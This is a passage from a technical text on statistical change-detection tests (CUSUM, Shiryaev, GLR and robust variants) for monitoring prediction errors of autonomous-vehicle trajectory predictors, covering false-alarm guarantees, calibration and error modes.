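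The proof of the false-alarm guarantee is adapted from one that Veeravalli and Banerjee give for a related test. For every past step $k$, we multiply the likelihood ratios $g/f$ of all the errors from $k$ to now. In normal traffic each ratio averages exactly 1, because $\int f \cdot (g/f) = \int g = 1$. Each product therefore averages 1, and after $n$ steps the $n$ products add up to $n$ on average. The alarm comes at a random step, but by a theorem on stopping times, the average sum of the products at the alarm still equals the average number of steps taken. CUSUM raises the alarm only when the largest product has reached $e^b$, and the sum is at least as large as its largest term. So the average number of steps to a false alarm is at least $e^b$.

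Detection delay grows roughly linearly with the threshold $b$, while the guaranteed MTFA grows exponentially. After the onset, $W$ rises by $\text{KL}(g,f)$ per step on average, so it takes about $b/\text{KL}(g,f)$ steps to reach $b$. In normal traffic, $W$ drifts down and can reach $b$ only through a run of errors that together are at least $e^b$ times as probable under $g$ as under $f$. The chance of such a run from any given starting step is at most $e^{-b}$. Adding 2.3 to the threshold therefore multiplies the guaranteed MTFA by ten, and in the worked example it adds 4.6 steps of delay.

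For that example, we can calculate both quantities more precisely with an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky consider accurate enough only when the two distributions are fairly close. With $x = b + 1.166$, where the added constant allows for $W$ overshooting the threshold, it gives

$$\text{MTFA} \approx 2\,(e^{x} - x - 1), \qquad \text{WADD} \approx 2\,(x - 1 + e^{-x}).$$

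| Threshold $b$ | Guaranteed MTFA, $e^b$ | Approximate MTFA | $b/\text{KL}$ | Approximate WADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 340 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 148 | 940 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 403 | 2,570 | 12 | 12.3 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 7,020 | 14 | 14.3 |

The delay formula is close, but false alarms are about six times less frequent than the guaranteed limit, because the proof leaves out the overshoot and every product except the largest.

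The detection delay depends on the KL divergence at least as much as on the threshold. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots delay against the logarithm of the MTFA for a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, and the slope is close to $1/\text{KL}$, about 3.6 steps per unit. Guo and colleagues report a divergence of 0.2026 for the average displacement error of the FQA predictor on ApolloScape. At that value, a threshold of 7 implies a delay of roughly 35 errors, compared with 14 in the worked example.

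### Nearly optimal and exactly optimal

Lorden's theorem shows that, as the required MTFA grows without limit, the smallest WADD achievable with a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ is $\ln(1/\alpha)/\text{KL}(g,f)$, up to a factor that approaches 1. CUSUM with $b = \ln(1/\alpha)$ achieves this. So would a rule that is always ten steps slower than the best one, because ten steps become negligible as the delays grow, but ten steps may be most of the time a vehicle has.

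Moustakides proved that the CUSUM test is exactly optimal when its MTFA equals the required value. Xie and colleagues add that this result holds for a version that applies the floor before adding the new score rather than after. With a positive threshold, both versions raise the alarm at the same step.

The exact result does not apply to the threshold $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which usually gives a longer MTFA than required. If the worked example requires an MTFA of at least 1,100 steps, the formula gives $b = 7$, with an actual MTFA of about 7,000 steps and a WADD of 14.3 steps. A threshold of 5.15, chosen by measuring the MTFA instead of relying on the formula, also meets the requirement and lowers the WADD to 10.6 steps.

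WADD is often criticised as too pessimistic, but with CUSUM its worst case can be common. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result by Moustakides, in which WADD corresponds to an adversary who watches the errors and starts the change at the worst moment. Falling debris doesn't respond to the errors, but it can still start a change at such a moment, because the worst moment for CUSUM is any step at which $W$ is zero. A higher value gives the test a head start. In the worked example, $W$ is zero in about half of all normal steps. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that the worst-case delay is the same for every onset. The designer can therefore estimate WADD by simulating runs in which the change is present from the first step, without searching over onsets or past errors.

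### How simpler rules waste evidence

To match CUSUM's false alarm rate in the worked example, a fixed limit on single errors has to be so high that normal errors almost never exceed it. Most errors after the change don't exceed a limit that high either.

| MTFA (steps) | Limit on single errors | WADD with the limit | CUSUM threshold | WADD with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 2.75 | 25 | 4 | 8.3 |
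| 7,000 | 3.63 | 230 | 7 | 14.3 |

None of the six changed errors in the worked example reaches 2.75, so the limit would have missed all of them. Xie and colleagues call this "information loss". However, a limit maximises the probability of an alarm at the step where the change occurs, so it is a reasonable extra safeguard against a sudden, huge error, though not against a modest, lasting one.

The moving z-score, which Guo and colleagues use as a baseline, compares the newest error with the last $w$ errors, including the newest one. It subtracts their mean $\bar e_t$ and divides by their standard deviation $s_t$:

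$$z_t = \frac{e_t - \bar e_t}{s_t}, \qquad \text{alarm when } |z_t| > b .$$

This rule needs neither $f$ nor $g$, but it adapts to the change it is supposed to detect. Adding a constant to every error in the window, or multiplying every error by a positive constant, does not change the z-score. If the onset shifts or scales the errors, then once the window contains only changed errors, the z-scores have the same distribution as in normal traffic. If the rule misses the change in the first $w-1$ steps, it will later raise an alarm only by chance, at the old false alarm rate.

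Including the newest error in the window causes a second problem, because a large error also raises the mean and standard deviation that the rule compares it with. The z-score therefore can't exceed $\sqrt{w-1}$. With a window of ten errors and a threshold of 3, the alarm can't go off, however large the error. At step 10 of the worked example, where CUSUM raises its alarm, the z-score over all ten errors is only 1.3. Because the rule uses an absolute value, a sudden fall in the errors can also trigger an alarm.

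Guo and colleagues' other baseline is a chi-square statistic, which they write as the sum of $(g-f)^2/f$ over the errors in a window. Squaring removes the sign of the evidence, so the statistic rises whether an error points to normal or changed traffic. In the worked example, an error of 0, typical of normal traffic, adds 0.06, and an error of 1, typical of changed traffic, adds 0.10. CUSUM scores the same errors −0.5 and +0.5.

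### A known chance of change

Shiryaev's test would suit a designer who knew how often changes occur. It needs a prior distribution for the onset, usually a geometric one, in which each step has the same probability $\rho$ of being the onset if none has occurred yet. The test then updates the probability $p_t$ that the change has already happened:

$$\tilde p = p_{t-1} + (1-p_{t-1})\rho, \qquad p_t = \frac{\tilde p\, g(e_t)}{\tilde p\, g(e_t) + (1-\tilde p)\, f(e_t)} .$$

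The first formula adds the chance that the change has come at this step, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the new error. Raising an alarm when $p_t \ge 1-\alpha$ keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below $\alpha$. If the threshold makes that probability exactly $\alpha$, no other rule that meets the limit has a shorter average delay.

A threshold on $p_t$ is easier to interpret than one on $W$, because $p_t = 0.99$ means a 99% probability that the traffic has changed. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the test with the same two bell curves and $\rho = 0.01$. At a threshold of about 0.99, the probability of a false alarm was 0.56% and the average delay was 13.9 steps. These figures average over onset times and count false alarms per run instead of per step, so they are not comparable with those in the CUSUM tables.

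The value of $p_t$ depends heavily on the prior. With $\rho = 0.01$, the onset comes after 100 steps on average, and the ten errors in the worked example bring $p_t$ to 87%. With $\rho = 0.0001$, they bring it to about 6%. Nobody has reliable figures for how often traffic becomes unpredictable to a particular predictor. The chance must also be higher at some steps than at others, for example near roadworks or when snow is forecast.

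Letting $\rho$ go to zero gives the Shiryaev-Roberts test, which needs no prior. It sums the likelihood-ratio products over all possible onsets, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. It is as good as CUSUM in terms of Lorden's limit and takes equally little computation.

### Measuring the MTFA on recorded drives

Fitted mixtures have no formula as convenient as the one for two equal bell curves, so the designer has to measure the MTFA. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to adjust the CUSUM threshold on normal data until the average run before a false alarm reaches the chosen length.

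For a vehicle, the designer starts with $b = \ln(1/\alpha)$ and runs the test on errors from held-out normal drives, resetting $W$ to zero after each alarm. The total number of steps divided by the number of alarms gives an estimate of the MTFA. If the estimate is longer than required, the designer lowers $b$, and if it is shorter, raises it. Once one threshold is known to be too low and another too high, the designer tries the midpoint between them, and repeats this until the estimate is close enough to the required MTFA.

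Estimating the MTFA precisely takes a lot of driving data. The waiting times between false alarms are roughly exponential, so an estimate based on $K$ independent alarms has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, or about 30% for ten alarms and 10% for 100. Confirming an MTFA of 7,000 steps to within 10% therefore takes about 700,000 steps. ApolloScape's 50 minutes, at two steps per second, provide only 6,000 steps for a monitor that scores one road user at a time. Even if the test raised no alarms in that time, the designer could claim with 95% confidence only that the MTFA exceeds 2,000 steps.

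The designer can instead measure the MTFA at several low thresholds, where alarms are frequent, and plot its logarithm against $b$. The points should lie near a straight line, which the designer can extend to higher thresholds. In the worked example, each additional unit of $b$ multiplies the MTFA by about 2.7. Extending the line is risky if rare large errors matter more at high thresholds than at low ones.

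Delays also need averaging over many runs. Xie and colleagues plot a single run in which the mean shifts by only 0.1 standard deviations at step 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 steps after the shift. Siegmund's approximation gives a worst-case average delay of about 250 steps for that set-up, so the delay in the plotted run was unusually short. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM raises a false alarm at step 112 of the same run.

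### Correlated errors

The guarantee of $e^b$ steps assumes independent errors, but successive prediction errors are correlated because the forecasts overlap. Positive correlation makes high scores cluster, so a single chance event can push $W$ to the threshold. Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017), on detecting changes in autocorrelated data, cites work from the early 1990s on CUSUM for correlated observations.

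An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the two bell curves are the same as in the worked example, but every error arrives twice in a row. Both copies have the same score, so $W$ moves twice as far for each distinct error. A threshold of 7 then works like a threshold of 3.5 on independent errors that arrive once every two steps. With groups of three it works like 2.33, and with groups of six like 1.17. Siegmund's approximation gives the following figures, in which delays count whole groups.

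| Errors arrive | MTFA at $b=7$ (steps) | $b$ needed for an MTFA of 1,100 | WADD at that $b$ (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| independently | 7,020 | 5.2 | 11 |
| in identical pairs | 400 | 8.9 | 19 |
| in identical threes | 170 | 12.2 | 25 |
| in identical sixes | 80 | 20.5 | 43 |

With identical pairs, the MTFA is already well below the 1,100 steps that the formula guarantees. Real errors are not exact copies, but the last row is still plausible because, in the earlier model of overlapping forecasts, six successive ApolloScape errors are equivalent to about one independent error.

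Replaying whole drives in their original order corrects the calibration, because the recorded errors contain the correlation. The search then gives a threshold near 9 for pairs or 20 for groups of six, even if the designer doesn't know the errors are correlated. Drawing independent errors from the fitted $f$, or shuffling the recorded ones, would give about 7,000 steps for every row of the table and hide the correlation. The plot of the logarithm of the MTFA against $b$ is a useful check. If raising $b$ by one multiplies the MTFA by only about 1.6 instead of 2.7, the errors are probably correlated, or the tail of $f$ is too thin.

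Replay can't make up for traffic that the recordings lack. It also makes the number of alarms look more informative than it is. If two drives out of fifty produce most of the false alarms, perhaps because both went through the same crowded junction, the estimate depends mainly on those two drives. The designer can check this by repeatedly drawing fifty drives at random from the original fifty, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the threshold each time. If the thresholds vary widely, the calibration needs more drives.

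Calibration restores the false alarm rate at the price of a longer delay, as the last column of the table shows. A designer can sometimes recover part of that delay by modelling the correlation. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a generalised CUSUM that scores each error by its probability given all the errors before it:

$$\ell_t = \ln \frac{g(e_t \mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})}{f(e_t \mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})} .$$

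An error that just repeats the previous one then adds almost nothing. The guarantee of at least $e^b$ steps holds again, and under the conditions of Lai's theorem the test is optimal in Lorden's sense. But the designer has to know how each error depends on earlier ones, both before and after the onset. Recorded drives can provide this for the period before the onset, but rarely for the period after it.

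## When the new behaviour is unknown: approximate and robust tests

CUSUM needs both $f$ and $g$. Developers can estimate $f$ from recordings of normal traffic, but they have no comparable data for $g$. If they had enough recordings of drivers swerving around debris to estimate $g$, they could have trained the predictor on them. The designer therefore has to substitute another distribution for $g$, and needs to know how much it can differ from $g$ before the test stops working.

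### The drift condition

Let $\hat g$ be the distribution that the test uses in place of $g$, and $\hat f$ the one it uses for $f$, which may be exact. The test runs as before with the score $\ln(\hat g/\hat f)$, but the errors still follow the true $f$ and $g$. The average score per step, or drift, is then a difference between two KL divergences:

$$\text{before the onset: } \text{KL}(f,\hat f)-\text{KL}(f,\hat g), \qquad \text{after it: } \text{KL}(g,\hat f)-\text{KL}(g,\hat g).$$

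Guo and colleagues call an approximation correct if the drift is negative before the onset and positive after it. So $\hat g$ can describe the changed errors poorly, as long as $\hat f$ describes them even worse.

Molloy (2020), in *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis*, gives bounds for a CUSUM test built on the wrong distributions. If the drift after the onset is a positive number $D$, the WADD is at most about $b/D$ steps for high thresholds. The guarantee of at least $e^b$ steps between false alarms requires the ratio $\hat g/\hat f$ to average no more than 1 in normal traffic. This is a stricter condition than negative drift, which only requires the logarithm of the ratio to have a negative average.

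A designer who uses the true $f$ meets this condition automatically, because the ratio then averages exactly 1 for any $\hat g$, as it did for $g$. If the errors are also independent, a bad guess at $g$ lengthens the delay but doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee. A bad $\hat f$ can break the guarantee, and Molloy warns that the delay may then exceed the MTFA.

If the drift is negative after the onset, a chance run of high scores can still reach the threshold and raise an alarm. But the delay then grows exponentially with the threshold, as the MTFA does, instead of linearly.

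### Bell curves in place of the true distributions

Guo and colleagues first suppose that the designer knows the mean $\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$ of the changed errors but not the shape of their distribution. The test keeps the fitted mixture $f$ and replaces $g$ with a single bell curve:

$$W_t=\max\Big(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{\mathcal N(e_t\mid\mu_g,\sigma_g^2)}{f(e_t)}\Big).$$

The drift before the onset is $-\text{KL}(f,\hat g)$, which is always negative. After the onset it is $\text{KL}(g,f)-\text{KL}(g,\hat g)$, which can have either sign.

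The drift after the onset can be negative even when the mean and variance are right. Suppose that errors before the change form two separate peaks, each with standard deviation 1, with 77.5% of them around 0 and 22.5% around 10, in standardised units. The weights are those Guo and Su fitted for GRIP++ on ApolloScape in 2025, but the positions of the peaks are invented. If the traffic then becomes harder and half the errors come from each peak, the errors have mean 5 and variance 26. A bell curve $\hat g$ with that mean and variance puts much of its probability between the peaks, where almost no errors fall. $\text{KL}(g,f)$ is 0.18 and $\text{KL}(g,\hat g)$ is 0.94, so the drift is 0.18 − 0.94 = −0.76.

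If the designer knows only the mean and variance of both the normal and the new errors, the test replaces the two distributions with Gaussians, $\hat f$ for the normal errors and $\hat g$ for the new ones. The two drifts then always have the right signs, provided that the means and variances are correct, although Guo and colleagues write that the signs are not determined in general. The logarithm of a ratio of two Gaussians is a quadratic function of the error, so its average depends only on the mean and variance of the errors, which the Gaussians match. The drift is therefore $-\text{KL}(\hat f,\hat g)$ before the onset and $+\text{KL}(\hat g,\hat f)$ after it. In the two-peak example, these drifts are −0.17 and +0.24, so the cruder test detects a change that the better-informed one misses.

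But the cruder test raises more false alarms. In the same example, the ratio $\hat g/\hat f$ averages 1.09 in normal traffic, just above the limit of 1. With independent errors, the MTFA then grows roughly as $e^{0.71b}$ instead of $e^b$, so raising the threshold by one only doubles it. The designer has to set the threshold from recorded drives, because the formula $b=\ln(1/\alpha)$ would set it too low.

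Guo and colleagues checked the signs numerically, and they were correct in every case. The sizes are less reliable, because the paper contains two sets of values for the same case, the ADE of the FQA predictor on ApolloScape.

| Test | Drift | From the listed KL divergences | From the later summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both distributions known | after | +0.20 | +1.01 |
| Bell curve for $g$ | before | −0.40 | −0.99 |
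| Bell curve for $g$ | after | +0.16 | +0.85 |
| Bell curves for both | before | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Bell curves for both | after | +0.25 | +0.51 |

The listed divergences can't all be right. If two bell curves give a drift of +0.25 after the onset, the drift before it must be −0.14 or lower, so −0.05 is too close to zero. The values in the later summary are consistent with this limit. With a threshold of 7, the summary's divergence of 1.01 implies a delay of about 7 errors, while the 0.2026 quoted earlier implies about 35.

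Both tests also assume knowledge that is hard to get. The mean and variance of the errors around falling debris are easier to guess than the full distribution, but someone still has to guess them. For $g$ itself, Guo and Su suggest domain knowledge, incident logs or simulation, all of which cover only changes that someone has already thought of.

### Testing for a minimum shift

The third approach needs no data from after the onset. The designer chooses the smallest rise in the errors worth detecting, $\kappa$, and uses the normal distribution moved up by that amount as $\hat g$:

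$$W_t=\max\Big(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f(e_t-\kappa)}{f(e_t)}\Big).$$

Guo and colleagues chose this form because the distributions they fitted to errors after the change looked roughly like shifted copies of the normal ones. They suggest setting $\kappa$ from prior knowledge or the standard deviation of normal errors.

If $f$ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score is $\kappa e-\kappa^2/2$. Let the true shift be $\eta$. After the onset the errors average $\eta$, so the drift is

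$$\kappa\eta-\frac{\kappa^2}{2},$$

which is positive only if $\kappa<2\eta$. Guo and colleagues plot three such tests for a true shift of 2.5. The one with $\kappa=1$ detects the change, and those with $\kappa=5$ and $\kappa=10$ don't. The formula gives the same pattern.

| $\kappa$ | Drift before the onset | Drift after a shift of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| 2.5 | −3.1 | +3.1 |
| 5 | −12.5 | 0 |
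| 10 | −50 | −25 |

At $\kappa=10$ the changed errors are much closer to normal errors than to the enormous ones the test is designed to detect. At $\kappa=5$ they lie exactly halfway between the two, and the statistic can reach the threshold only through random fluctuation. In *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) state the same limit in terms of the actual change, noting that the test can have almost no power against changes less than half the assumed size.

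It is safer to set $\kappa$ too low than too high. The drift is largest when $\kappa$ equals the true shift $\eta$, where it is $\eta^2/2$. Setting $\kappa$ to half the true shift still gives 75% of this maximum, and setting it to a tenth gives 19%. Setting $\kappa$ 50% too high also gives 75%, but setting it 100% too high gives zero drift.

The unit of $\kappa$ matters as much as its value. Guo and Su use $\kappa=1$ throughout their 2025 experiments but don't state whether it refers to metres or to logarithms. In one of their comparisons, the average ADE of GRIP++ rises from 7.29 to 9.24 metres. In metres, the shift is almost 2, well above $\kappa$. On the log scale, it is only 0.24, less than half of $\kappa$, and with a bell-shaped $f$ the drift would be negative. A designer working with logarithms could instead set $\kappa=\ln 2\approx0.69$, which corresponds to a doubling of the error.

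### The robustness theorem and a counterexample

Guo and colleagues claim that this test is optimal, as well as having a positive drift. Suppose the family of possible changes contains every shift of at least $\kappa$ and every mixture of such shifts. According to their theorem, no other test has a shorter worst-case delay over this family as the permitted false alarm rate goes to zero.

Such theorems use the ordinary CUSUM test built for the member of the family that is hardest to detect, called the least favourable distribution. If the test detects every other member at least as fast, its worst case is the hardest member, for which CUSUM is optimal. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) proves this under a condition called joint stochastic boundedness. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the same approach can also allow for uncertainty about $f$.

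Guo and colleagues rely on a looser condition, weak stochastic boundedness, which Timothy Molloy and Jason Ford used in a 2017 paper on robust change detection. Molloy restates it in 2020. When $f$ is known, it requires, for every $g$ in the family,

$$\text{KL}(g,f)-\text{KL}(g,\hat g)\;\ge\;\text{KL}(\hat g,f), \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int f\,\frac{\hat g}{f}\le 1 .$$

The left side of the first inequality is the drift when the true distribution is $g$, and the right side is the drift when it is $\hat g$. The inequality requires every change in the family to give at least as large a drift as the minimum shift. The second inequality is the false-alarm condition, which holds automatically here.

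In their proof, Guo and colleagues only state that the minimum shift satisfies these conditions and give the citation, without restricting the shape of $f$. Guo and Su repeat the claim in 2025, adding only that errors can't be negative. But the first inequality can fail when $f$ has two peaks, and both papers report an $f$ with two peaks.

Take the two-peaked $f$ again, with 77.5% of errors around 0 and 22.5% around 10, and let $\kappa=1$. Suppose every error rises by 7, moving the peaks to 7 and 17. Under $f$, an error of 7 is most likely an unusually small error from the peak at 10. Shifting $f$ up by 1 moves that peak to 11, which makes an error of 7 less likely, so its score is −3.5. An error of 17 scores +6.5.

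Some of the errors in the lower group fall below 6, where the peak at 0 begins to matter and the score can be as high as +4.3. Integrating over the whole group gives an average of about −2.54. The drift is therefore

$$0.775\times(-2.54)+0.225\times 6.5\approx-0.50,$$

whereas the condition requires at least +0.50. Other shifts show how narrow the blind spot is.

| True shift | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
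|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with $\kappa=1$ | +0.50 | +1.50 | +3.02 | +0.55 | −0.50 | −0.16 | +0.76 |

So the theorem is false as stated, and so is the remark after it that the drift has the right sign for every change in the family. The change is large, with a KL divergence from $f$ of about 10, and a test designed for $g$ would usually raise the alarm at the first or second error after the change.

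How much this matters depends on the threshold and the order of the errors. With independent errors and a threshold of 7, the alarm would still come within about ten steps on average, because a single error near 17 brings the statistic almost to the threshold. But on motorways, low and high errors come in long spells. If the change arrives in a low spell, every error is close to 7 until the spell ends. The drift is then −2.5, so the statistic stays at or near zero most of that time, although every forecast is far worse than before.

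The theorem holds if the score never falls as the error rises, that is, if $f(e-\kappa)/f(e)$ is a non-decreasing function of $e$ (a monotone likelihood ratio). Larger errors then never get lower scores, so any shift larger than $\kappa$ produces at least as much drift as a shift of $\kappa$. The same is true of mixtures of these shifts, because the drift of a mixture is the weighted average of the drifts of its parts.

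The ratio is monotone for every $\kappa$ if $f$ is log-concave, which means the logarithm of $f$ never curves upwards. A single bell curve is log-concave, but a mixture of two with equal widths is log-concave only if their means are at most two standard deviations apart. Mixtures with unequal widths are often not log-concave either. The designer can check a fitted $f$ by plotting the score against the error. In the counterexample, the score rises to +4.3 at an error of about 4.9, falls to −4 at about 6.4 and then rises again.

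If the plot has such a dip, one remedy is to run the shift test on a single broad bell curve fitted to all the normal errors. In the example, that curve has mean 2.25 and standard deviation 4.3. The drift after a shift of 7 becomes +0.35, but the drift after a shift of 1 falls from +0.50 to +0.03, so a shift that small takes about 18 times as long to detect.

Guo and Su's 2025 test compares each error only with the peak it most probably came from. The problem remains, because the test would assign an error of 7 to the peak at 10 and still score it −3.5.

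### Estimating the change from the errors

Instead of fixing the size of the change in advance, the monitor can look for the size that best explains the recent errors. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test takes a family of possible distributions $g_\theta$, where $\theta$ might be the size of the shift, and maximises over both the onset and $\theta$:

$$G_t=\max_{k\le t}\;\sup_\theta\;\sum_{i=k}^{t}\ln\frac{g_\theta(e_i)}{f(e_i)} .$$

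When $f$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the size of the upward shift is unknown, the best $\theta$ for any stretch of errors is their average, if that is positive. A stretch of $w$ errors with average $\bar e$ then contributes $w\bar e^2/2$. In the ten-error example from the previous section, the last six errors average 1.35 and give 5.5, the largest value for any stretch. The test therefore places the onset correctly at step 5 but estimates the shift as 1.35, when the true shift is 1. CUSUM, which assumed a shift of 1, reached 5.1.

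The GLR statistic is also higher in normal traffic, because it uses the best-fitting $\theta$ there too, so the test needs a higher threshold for the same MTFA. It also lacks CUSUM's simple recursion. As Xie and colleagues explain, the GLR statistic generally can't be updated from its previous value, because each new error can change the best $\theta$ for every possible onset. The mixture test, which replaces the maximum over $\theta$ with a weighted average, usually has no simple recursion either.

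The computation is often manageable for a trajectory monitor. At two errors per second, an hour's drive produces 7,200 errors, and a vehicle's computer can easily compare 7,200 running sums twice a second. The computation becomes a serious problem when $g_\theta$ is itself a mixture, because every possible onset then needs its own numerical fit.

Several methods reduce the computation. Lorden's 1971 paper included a test for all shifts above a minimum. It runs an ordinary CUSUM for the minimum shift and considers only onsets since that statistic was last zero. Romano and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a minimum. It stores the best score for each possible shift as a chain of quadratic curves and discards any curve that can no longer be the highest. The chain grows only with the logarithm of the number of errors, and processing the millionth error takes about as much computation as evaluating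 15 quadratics. The algorithm is exact for a change in the mean of bell-shaped data, so it can't be applied directly to a two-peaked $f$.

Window-limited tests consider only onsets within the last $m$ steps, which limits both the computation and the evidence a test can accumulate. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is about 0.03, so CUSUM needs roughly 220 errors to reach a threshold of 7. A window of 50 errors would contribute only about 1.6 towards that threshold on average. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues, a moving-window test on 50 observations detected a shift of one standard deviation but missed a shift of 0.2. Xie and colleagues note that a window-limited GLR test can be asymptotically optimal in certain cases if the window is matched to the required false alarm rate.

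*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* keeps the recursion and uses the window only to estimate $\theta$. The estimate has to leave out the error being scored. Otherwise the test would fit $g$ to that same error, the ratio would no longer average 1 in normal traffic, and the false-alarm guarantee would be lost.

Estimating the new distribution makes the drift condition harder to meet. If $f$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the estimate is an average over $w$ errors, the drift is $\eta^2/2-1/(2w)$ once the window contains only changed errors. For a shift of 1 and a window of ten, it falls from 0.50 to 0.45. In normal traffic the estimate stays near zero, so $\hat g$ almost coincides with $f$ and the drift is only −0.05. The method therefore requires the possible changes to lie at least a known distance from $f$, so the designer still has to choose a minimum change.

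A small set of shift tests is simpler. The designer can run four of them, with $\kappa$ equal to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations, and raise the alarm when any one reaches the threshold. Adding $\ln 4\approx1.4$ to the threshold preserves the guaranteed MTFA. For a bell-shaped $f$ and any true shift between 0.5 and 4 standard deviations, at least one of the tests has 89% or more of the best possible drift. Since the four tests need only four additions per step, this looks like the best trade-off between performance and computation for a monitor whose $f$ passes the monotonicity check. Molloy also cites studies in which robust tests with a fixed $\hat g$ outperformed GLR tests, which estimate the new behaviour from the data.

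### Wider spread, better forecasts and slow change

All the shift tests are designed to detect larger errors, but a change can also make the errors more variable without raising their average. Let $f$ be a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the onset triple the standard deviation. The KL divergence is 2.9, so a test designed for the true $g$ would need only a few errors to detect the change. The shift test with $\kappa=1$ has a linear score, so its drift depends only on the mean and stays at −0.5. It can still raise an alarm because the more variable scores sometimes push their running sum over the threshold by chance. Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of about 19 steps at a threshold of 7 and about 73 steps at a threshold of 14.

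A bell curve with the larger variance would detect this change quickly, but if $\hat g$ is wider than $f$, unusually small errors also count as evidence of a change, because extreme values on both sides are more probable under the wider curve. Suppose the errors are logarithms of the ADE, $f$ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\hat g$ is one with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. A one-centimetre error in the forecast for a parked car then scores +6.0, almost enough to raise an alarm at a threshold of 7. The ten-centimetre floor described earlier reduces this score to +0.6. The shift test with $\kappa=1$ correctly gives the one-centimetre error a negative score, −5.1, because the forecast was nearly perfect.

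A test for greater spread should therefore exclude improvements, for instance by setting every positive score for a below-average error to zero. The designer can run it alongside the shift tests, again raising the threshold to allow for the extra test.

Errors can also rise gradually, as they might when snow settles. Suppose the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations per step from the onset. The score of a shift test with $\kappa=1$ stays negative on average until the mean has risen by 0.5, which takes 50 steps. The statistic then climbs at an increasing rate and, ignoring random fluctuations, reaches a threshold of 7 after another 37 steps, for a total of 87. The total is 78 steps with $\kappa=0.5$ and 126 with $\kappa=2$. With a smaller $\kappa$, the statistic starts climbing sooner but climbs more slowly. Reducing $\kappa$ below 0.5 therefore doesn't help, and at $\kappa=0.25$ the total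 is 87 steps again.

Slow change is also a reason not to keep refitting $f$ to recent errors during a drive. If the refitting keeps up with the growing errors as snow builds up, $f$ will include each increase before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. Refitting between drives carries the same risk unless someone first confirms that the traffic and the forecasts were normal.

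## When normal errors switch between easy and hard traffic

Normal errors can change a lot during a drive even if the predictor works as well as before. When a car leaves a city centre for a motorway, the traffic becomes easier to forecast and the errors fall. The tests described so far compare every error with one fixed distribution $f$, which can't describe normal errors in both places.

### From the city centre to the motorway

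Suppose normal errors average 1.6 metres in the city and 0.8 metres on the motorway, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in both. A predictor failure adds 0.8 metres to every error, and the designer runs the shift test with $\kappa$ set to the same 0.8 metres. The drift per step depends on which recordings the designer used to fit $f$.

| Recordings used for $f$ | Normal motorway (mean 0.8 m) | Failure on the motorway (1.6 m) | Normal city (1.6 m) | Failure in the city (2.4 m) |
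|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −2 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| City | −6 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Both, in equal parts | −2.3 | 0 | 0 | +2.3 |

With the motorway $f$ and a threshold of 7, the test raises a false alarm about four steps after the car enters the city. With the city $f$, it misses the failure on the motorway. With the pooled $f$, the statistic has no drift in either of the middle columns, so only random fluctuation moves it. It reaches 7 after about 75 steps on average, whether the predictor has failed on the motorway or the car is driving normally through the city.

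The guarantee of about 1,100 steps between false alarms fails because the car stays in the city for hundreds of steps. It would hold if city and motorway errors arrived in random order, because the pooled $f$ would then be correct. The two middle columns are identical because the errors are identical, so a monitor that receives only errors can't tell the two cases apart without further information, such as how long high errors normally last.

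### Evidence for two error modes

In *Dynamic Aware*, the first version of their paper on adaptive detection, Guo and Su (2025) fitted Gaussian mixtures to the prediction errors of GRIP++ and FQA on ApolloScape, nuScenes and NGSIM. All six fits separated into a low-error and a high-error component, which they treat as two error modes. The weight of the high-error mode changed a great deal between versions, and ranges from 5.9% to 42.3% in the revised one.

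| Predictor and dataset | High-error weight, first version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ on NGSIM | 51.6% | 5.9% |
| GRIP++ on ApolloScape | 55.9% | 22.5% |
| FQA on ApolloScape | 20.9% | 42.3% |

The first version attributed FQA's lower share of high errors on ApolloScape to its attention mechanism, but in the revised fits FQA has the higher share. A designer should therefore adopt the two-mode idea from these papers but estimate the weights separately for each predictor and data pipeline.

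The order of the errors matters as well as their proportions. On motorways, Guo and Su found long low-error spells with occasional high-error episodes, which they attribute to lane changes and merging. At urban intersections, the errors switched often between low and high. They also plotted the number of road users, their maximum and average speeds, and map snapshots, and saw no change in any of them when the error mode switched. This visual comparison covers only a few scenes, but it suggests that a camera or a traffic count won't identify the mode. A vehicle can still use a map to distinguish a motorway from a city centre, so it could load a different $f$ for each type of road, and the test would only have to handle the shorter swings.

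In 2026 Guo and Su fitted hidden Markov models (HMMs) with different numbers of modes to the errors. In an HMM, the next mode depends only on the current one, and each mode has its own error distribution. The model with two modes fitted best. Guo and Su report one transition probability $p$ for each kind of traffic.

| Traffic | $p$ |
|---|---|
| Car-following | 0.15 |
| Stop-and-go congestion | 0.32 |
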